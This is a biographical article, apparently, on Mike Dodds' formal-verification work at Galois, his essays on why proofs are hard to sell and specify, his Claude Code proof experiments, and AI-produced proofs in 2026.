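Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues (2024) presented Daedalus, a language for preventing such errors. An engineer describes the format, and a compiler generates the parser in C++ or Haskell, including the check that n bytes are there. Engineers build large descriptions by combining small ones. A PDF reader also has to jump to positions given elsewhere in the file, and Daedalus has special constructs for that. DARPA funded the language under SafeDocs, a programme on the security of electronic documents. Galois names Daedalus among the projects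 Dodds led, and he is one of the paper's eight authors.

The team described 20 formats in Daedalus, including PDF and NITF, a format for military imagery. With the PDF Association, the body that maintains the standard, it built a reference parser for PDF. A red team, which attacks a system as an adversary would, then tested several PDF parsers and found no defects in this one alone. This is good evidence for generating parsers from descriptions, although the red team may have missed some flaws. SafeDocs also tested against hostile input, and the security firm Kudu Dynamics generated files for its evaluations. The PDF Association's *UNSAFE-DOCS* (2024) announced the release of more than five million test files from Kudu and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

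Writing a precise description also exposed problems in the standard. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes how the company helped find an ambiguity about embedded images that dated from the first version of PDF in 1993. The ambiguity means that different viewers can show completely different pictures for the same file.

Dodds nevertheless judged the formal specification of PDF to be neither descriptive nor normative. A descriptive specification would match what real PDF readers do. But users blame the reader when a file does not open, so each program tries to repair malformed files, and each does it slightly differently. A normative specification would say which files are correct and which behaviour is a bug, but nobody could settle that. The team drew a diagram of a large collection of files, which it called "the potato of doom". Some files clearly followed the standard and some were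 clearly attacks, but most were neither.

The red-team result is consistent with this judgement, because a parser can process every file without a memory error and still read a malformed one differently from the user's own program. Testing on millions of cases did not help, because there is no agreed answer to test against when programs disagree. After several years on the project, Dodds was proud of the work but saw no clear route to a specification that was both more rigorous and widely accepted.

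### Stellar, c2rust and CN

Dodds also co-wrote a 2020 paper on the protocol that the Stellar payment network uses to agree on transactions. Many such protocols require a fixed share of participants to agree. In Stellar, each participant declares whom it trusts, and those choices determine which groups can make a decision. The paper's proof covers safety, meaning that participants do not reach conflicting decisions, and liveness, meaning that they eventually reach one. It holds for any set of trust relationships that stays fixed, and it assumes that the network eventually delivers messages on time.

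The team modelled the protocol in the tool Ivy, which uses a simple logic, and showed in Isabelle that the simplification was valid. They believed this was the first machine-checked proof of both properties for a deployed protocol that tolerates dishonest participants. The proof covers a model of the protocol, so Stellar's software could still differ from that model. Galois does not list the project among those that Dodds led.

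That list does include c2rust, a tool maintained by the company Immunant that translates C into Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Immunant's *C2Rust* explains that the output is "unsafe" Rust, in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks. The translation behaves like the original C but lacks Rust's main benefit until someone rewrites it. According to Galois, several popular Rust packages use the tool.

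According to Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, Galois, Immunant and two universities are now working on successors under DARPA's TRACTOR programme. In *Translating C to Rust*, a set of slides that lists Dodds as the contact at Galois, Larson (2025) argued that migration is feasible only if it becomes about ten times more efficient. The proposal was to have language models suggest the difficult rewrites, guided by program analysis, and to catch their mistakes by testing and formal verification.

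CN, by contrast, leaves the code in C. It began at Cambridge. Peter Sewell, one of its designers there, had worked with Dodds when Dodds was a postdoctoral researcher. Galois is developing CN further with Cambridge, the University of Pennsylvania and other partners in VERSE, a project in DARPA's PROVERS programme. Dodds led Galois' work on CN but did not create the language.

A developer writes CN specifications next to the C code, first stating which memory a function may use and later adding what it should compute. CN takes its idea of memory ownership from separation logic. It can turn a specification into checks that run during ordinary tests, and can also use an SMT solver to try to prove that the code meets the specification for every input. As Galois' *VERSE* points out, a specification is therefore useful before anyone has a proof, which was rarely true of earlier tools. Both testing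 and proof now work, and Galois' *The VERSE Development Toolchain* repository packages CN for code editors and continuous integration. Galois still describes the language as under development.

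## How Dodds came to write about AI and proof

At Galois, Dodds spent a lot of time on sales calls, most of which ended without a project. In October 2024 he gave a talk about what he had learned trying to use formal methods in industry, which led to two essays. *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, which Galois had published by May 2025, is about why clients turn proofs down. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from June, is about systems where nobody can say what a proof should establish.

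### Why clients turn proofs down

Dodds thought that engineers mostly weigh costs and benefits sensibly, and that the benefits of most proof projects don't justify the costs. Enthusiasts for formal methods sometimes blame slow adoption instead on engineers who are conservative or don't know the tools. Projects such as seL4, a verified operating system kernel, show what is possible, but they had research funding. A company has to want the proof more than anything else it could do with the same money.

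Theorem-proving projects are hard to sell partly because they deliver most of their benefit at the end, when the main theorem is proved. Clients would ask what they could get for a certain number of months and dollars, and often it was just "some definitions". Dodds would then suggest four times as much time and eight times as much money, and most didn't call back. Testing is easier to sell because even a few tests will probably find a few bugs.

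Many clients also put little value on the benefit itself. Dodds recounted a colleague's conversation with a leader at a company that makes high-assurance systems. The company believed that its product was already more reliable than its competitors' and that reliability didn't affect sales, so a new correctness tool would only add costs. But the company couldn't sell the product without compliance tests, and engineers had to write millions of them by hand, which slowed releases.

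Even a client who cares about correctness may have something cheaper to try first, such as writing more tests or reviewing code. If proof comes only after all of that, its market shrinks to a few critical components, such as AWS LibCrypto, at rich and cautious organisations. Proof can't simply replace the cheaper methods, because certification rules often require particular kinds of testing. Dodds concluded that tools should combine proof and testing, as CN does.

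All this comes from one seller's memory, and he gives no counts. But some of these companies had called Galois because they were excited about formal methods, so companies in general are probably even less interested.

### Systems nobody can specify

*Specifications Don't Exist* opens with aliens who will destroy humanity unless they receive a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. Dodds thought this could be done with enough money, since researchers have already built CompCert, a verified compiler, and he guessed it would cost less than a series of Marvel films. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, money might not help, because nobody can say precisely what a browser is.

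In the essay, which Galois published, Dodds wrote that useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about, and to describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and the outside world. Designers and users tend to agree on them, and they tend to change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have specifications like this, and they are also the field's success stories. Dodds called such systems a "tiny and very unrepresentative niche". Most other software has manuals, slide decks, user stories and tests, which may not agree with one another. His main example was PDF, because each PDF reader program repairs broken files in its own way.

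Dodds doubted that one proposed response, having engineers write a formal specification before they build anything, would be worth the effort in most cases.

The essay's title overstates its argument, which is about complete specifications. Dodds pointed out that Rust's compiler enforces a simple specification, that a program will not cause memory errors, whatever else it does. In principle, engineers could prove the same of a browser without defining what a browser is. He hoped for more specifications that are useful straight away, as test cases are.

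The essay ends by discussing AI. Dodds expected that if proofs became easy to produce, people would quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want."

### From small analyses to cheap proofs

Dodds had been writing about AI for some months by then. In November 2024, Galois published *Function Argument Nullability Using an LLM*, which he wrote with Mark Tullsen and Stuart Pernsteiner. A pointer in C can be null, or point to nothing, but an ordinary Rust reference cannot, so anyone translating a C function into Rust needs to know which of its arguments may be null. The usual approach is to write a static analysis, a program that works this out from the code without running it. Dodds and his co-authors asked OpenAI's GPT-4o instead. Dodds described the method as cheap to build, expensive to run and sometimes wrong, which he considered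 a fine trade-off for some uses.

A month later, in the *Proofs in the Wild* slides, Dodds proposed using AI where a checker would catch its mistakes. He gave two reasons to expect rapid progress. A model can learn from its own attempts at a proof, because a proof checker reliably shows whether each one is correct. And as proofs get easier to write, people will write more of them, which adds to the small stock of training data. An early sign was AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that had solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought that if proofs became easy to produce, engineers could translate tens of millions of lines of C with a guarantee of memory safety, or add proofs to an operating system the size of Linux.

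The slides were much less hopeful about specifications. Part of the talk concerned guaranteed safe AI, a 2024 proposal to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. Dodds ranked systems by how hard they are to specify:

1. a cryptographic algorithm
2. an operating system
3. a document format
4. a system that controls physical equipment, such as a nuclear reactor
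5. a web browser
6. an AI tool that designs chemicals
7. a general conversational AI

He knew of industrial examples only for the first two. An operating system's specification might require that data not flow from high-security to low-security parts. Engineers can label the data and prove that every operation respects the labels, but they still have to decide how much of the hardware to model.

For the chemical tool, the rule might be "Do not generate chemicals that harm humans". Proving that the tool follows this rule would require a detailed probabilistic model of chemistry and human biology, a definition of harm that reflects law and social convention, and a theory of what people could make by combining the tool's products. Dodds saw almost no tools for this kind of work. He described a wide gap between the plausible uses of guaranteed safe AI and "science fiction".

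That same month OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and Dodds wrote a post about it that Galois published in January 2025. Most press coverage was about o3's score on a reasoning test, ARC-AGI, but Galois considered its 25% score on FrontierMath more important. FrontierMath consists of very hard math problems that its makers keep private, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Dodds noted that o3 was very expensive to run, but he expected the price to fall. The score was only indirect evidence about proof, because FrontierMath problems require easily checked answers rather than proofs.

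Before a programming-languages conference that January, he wrote that researchers in the field were "mostly in denial about AI". He argued that their tools could solve the problem of untrustworthy AI output, and that AI could make up for the shortage of engineers able to use those tools.

### Two experiments with Claude Code

Dodds taught himself Lean in 2025 and found it frustrating. He tried some AI models designed to prove individual theorems, but they didn't help much because most of his trouble wasn't with individual theorems. In one case, he couldn't prove a property he needed because he had chosen the wrong data type, and he had to rewrite several definitions and proofs. This work felt more like software engineering, so he turned to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can read files, run commands and revise its own work.

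Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from September 2025, describes the trial. The task was to formalise Dodds's 2009 paper on deny-guarantee, the logic that divides up threads' rights to change shared variables. He had forgotten almost all the details. Starting from an empty project, Claude converted the paper into plain text, wrote a plan and worked through it in stages. Dodds wrote almost no Lean himself and acted as "project manager", assigning each stage, reviewing the result and steering Claude when it went wrong.

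He told the agent to state each theorem before trying to prove it. A toy example looks like this:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` makes Lean accept the statement for now, so work can continue on the parts that depend on it. Later the agent replaces `sorry` with a proof, in this case `exact Nat.add_comm a b`, and runs Lean again. If Lean rejects the proof, the agent reads the error message and tries something else. Dodds thought this detailed feedback was partly why Claude did so well. About halfway through, he installed a tool that let the agent see what remained to be proved at each point, and its proofs improved noticeably.

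When he wrote the post, the project had covered about half the plan in 2,535 lines of Lean, of which about 1,232 were proof. The post also puts definitions at more than 60% of the code, which doesn't fit these counts, since the proofs alone make up nearly half. The quality of the agent's work varied:

| Outcome | How often | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate success | Rare | The agent got a large, complex task right in one attempt |
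| Slow progress | Typical | It went in the right direction but needed more rounds with Dodds |
| Thrashing | Fairly common | It kept trying similar fixes, often after a change to a core definition |
| Shallow mistakes | Fairly rare | It repeatedly failed to fix a simple error, often one of syntax |
| Deep mistakes | Rare | It misunderstood a concept, and neither Lean nor Dodds noticed at first |

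The deep mistakes took up the most time. Claude would write its misunderstandings into the comments, then treat them as correct when it read them later. Dodds needed his own experience of theorem proving to sort out the results. Mainly because of these mistakes, he judged that the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. This is an estimate, since he didn't do the work both ways.

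He also trusted the result less than he would have trusted an expert's. Lean checks that the theorems follow from the definitions, but it can't check that the definitions match the paper. If the agent had defined permissions so that no two could ever combine, every theorem beginning "if these two permissions combine" would be true whatever it concluded, and Lean would accept it.

In October 2025, Dodds first tried ACL2, an older and less widely used prover. In *Experimenting with ACL2 and Claude Code*, published on his own site, he reported proofs of more than 50 theorems translated from the textbook series *Software Foundations*. He also had Claude build a server that lets an agent keep an ACL2 session open. In his announcement, Dodds wrote that the whole exercise took about four hours. These were small to medium-sized textbook theorems, so proving them was an easier test than formalising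 a research paper.

Larger projects soon made both experiments look small. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou describes using a later version of Claude to prove in Rocq that one stage of a compiler is correct. A person guided the agent but wrote none of the proof code. The agent had a template, though, a proof about a closely related stage that had taken human experts several months. In August 2026, Claude began a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic says is 13 million lines long, about five thousand times the length of Dodds' project.

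### The April 2026 lecture

In a seminar abstract from autumn 2025, Dodds promised to explain why AI "will probably change everything". He made the case at length in a University of Washington lecture the following April. Three AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, one of them by writing its proofs in Lean. In the seminar abstract, Dodds argued that cheap mathematical reasoning could let engineers eliminate whole classes of bugs and verify AI-written code as fast as AI produces it. He added that AI systems may be the software most in need of proof, because they are becoming harder to understand while people give them more power.

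An unofficial digest of the lecture transcript, *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), gives more of the argument, though perhaps not in Dodds' own words. People write a specification in Lean, an AI produces both a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and Lean checks the proof. A more capable AI may write a change of 600,000 lines, which nobody can review, but it should also be better at proving that the change is safe. In *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, a LessWrong post from no later than March, von Hippel (2026) credits Dodds and Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing with coining the term "scalable formal oversight" for ideas of this kind. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel concedes that the approach would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, a limit that matches Dodds' example of the chemical tool.

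According to the digest, the lecture treated the cost of proof as a possibly solved problem and identified two harder ones that remain. One is modelling the world, because a proof doesn't protect against anything missing from its model of the language, operating system or hardware.

The other problem is specification. An AI that writes its own specification sets the standard by which its own work is judged. If people write it, they have to read and understand it, and the specification of seL4 is 5,000 lines long, compared with about 9,000 lines of C in the kernel. Someone in the audience pointed out that working on a proof also helps people improve the specification. A theorem that is too easy to prove is probably too weak, and one that is impossible to prove doesn't match the code. People who leave the proof to an AI may miss these signs.

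The digest also describes the very ambitious goal of running an AI agent inside layers of verified software, from its permission system down through the operating system to the hardware. Even with proofs that take little effort to produce, this may not be feasible.

### The forecasts and the results of late 2026

The lecture appears to be Dodds' latest public statement on the subject. Two much larger tests of his forecasts came in the autumn.

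Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs are about compiled code, so unlike the AWS proofs, they don't have to assume that the compiler is correct. While working on the proofs, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

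The properties were about security, and Anthropic presents the method as "turning tests into proofs", which suggests that the specifications were modest. An OSS-Fuzz-style test feeds inputs to a library and checks for a crash or similar fault, and the matching theorem would be that no input causes one. Nobody has to define everything the library should do, which is close to what Dodds had hoped for in 2025, when he praised test cases as partial specifications that are immediately useful. But such a theorem would not show, for instance, that an image library produces the right picture.

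In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. They reported over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million, so the two figures presumably count different things. People also took part in the work, which Ferreira (2026) calls "human-bot cooperation" in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

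EconoTimes explains that DeepMind verified selected guarantees for a harness, a small program that uses the code for one-to-one sessions and messages in Signal's libsignal library. The proof does not cover the rest of libsignal, so it is narrower than the announcement's title might suggest.

Dodds was right that proofs would come to take much less effort, and it happened quickly. His prediction that people would then struggle to specify what software should do is still open, since neither the Signal project nor the work on the 123 libraries had to specify anything like a browser. Signal's encryption is a cryptographic protocol, the easiest kind of system on his list, and the work on the libraries seems to have avoided the need for complete specifications.

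Some specialists already see the shift he expected. Tolmach and Klaus write that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a proof of correctness.

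The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expects a different obstacle. In *Prediction*, he agrees with Dodds that cost has held verification back. As of 2009, the seL4 proof had taken 20 person-years and required 23 lines of proof for every line of C. But he suspects that once AI removes that cost, the limiting factor will be the culture change needed for people to realise that formal methods have become practical.

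Kleppmann also expects the difficulty to move to specifications, but he considers this manageable because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. That is true of a kernel or a cryptographic library. Dodds objects that for software such as browsers and word processors, the people involved may never agree on what the specification should say. Dodds also has less reason than Kleppmann to worry about culture, since in his experience engineers adopt a tool when it is worth the effort. The autumn results can't settle this disagreement, because AI companies led both projects and ordinary engineering teams have yet to decide whether they want such proofs for their own code.
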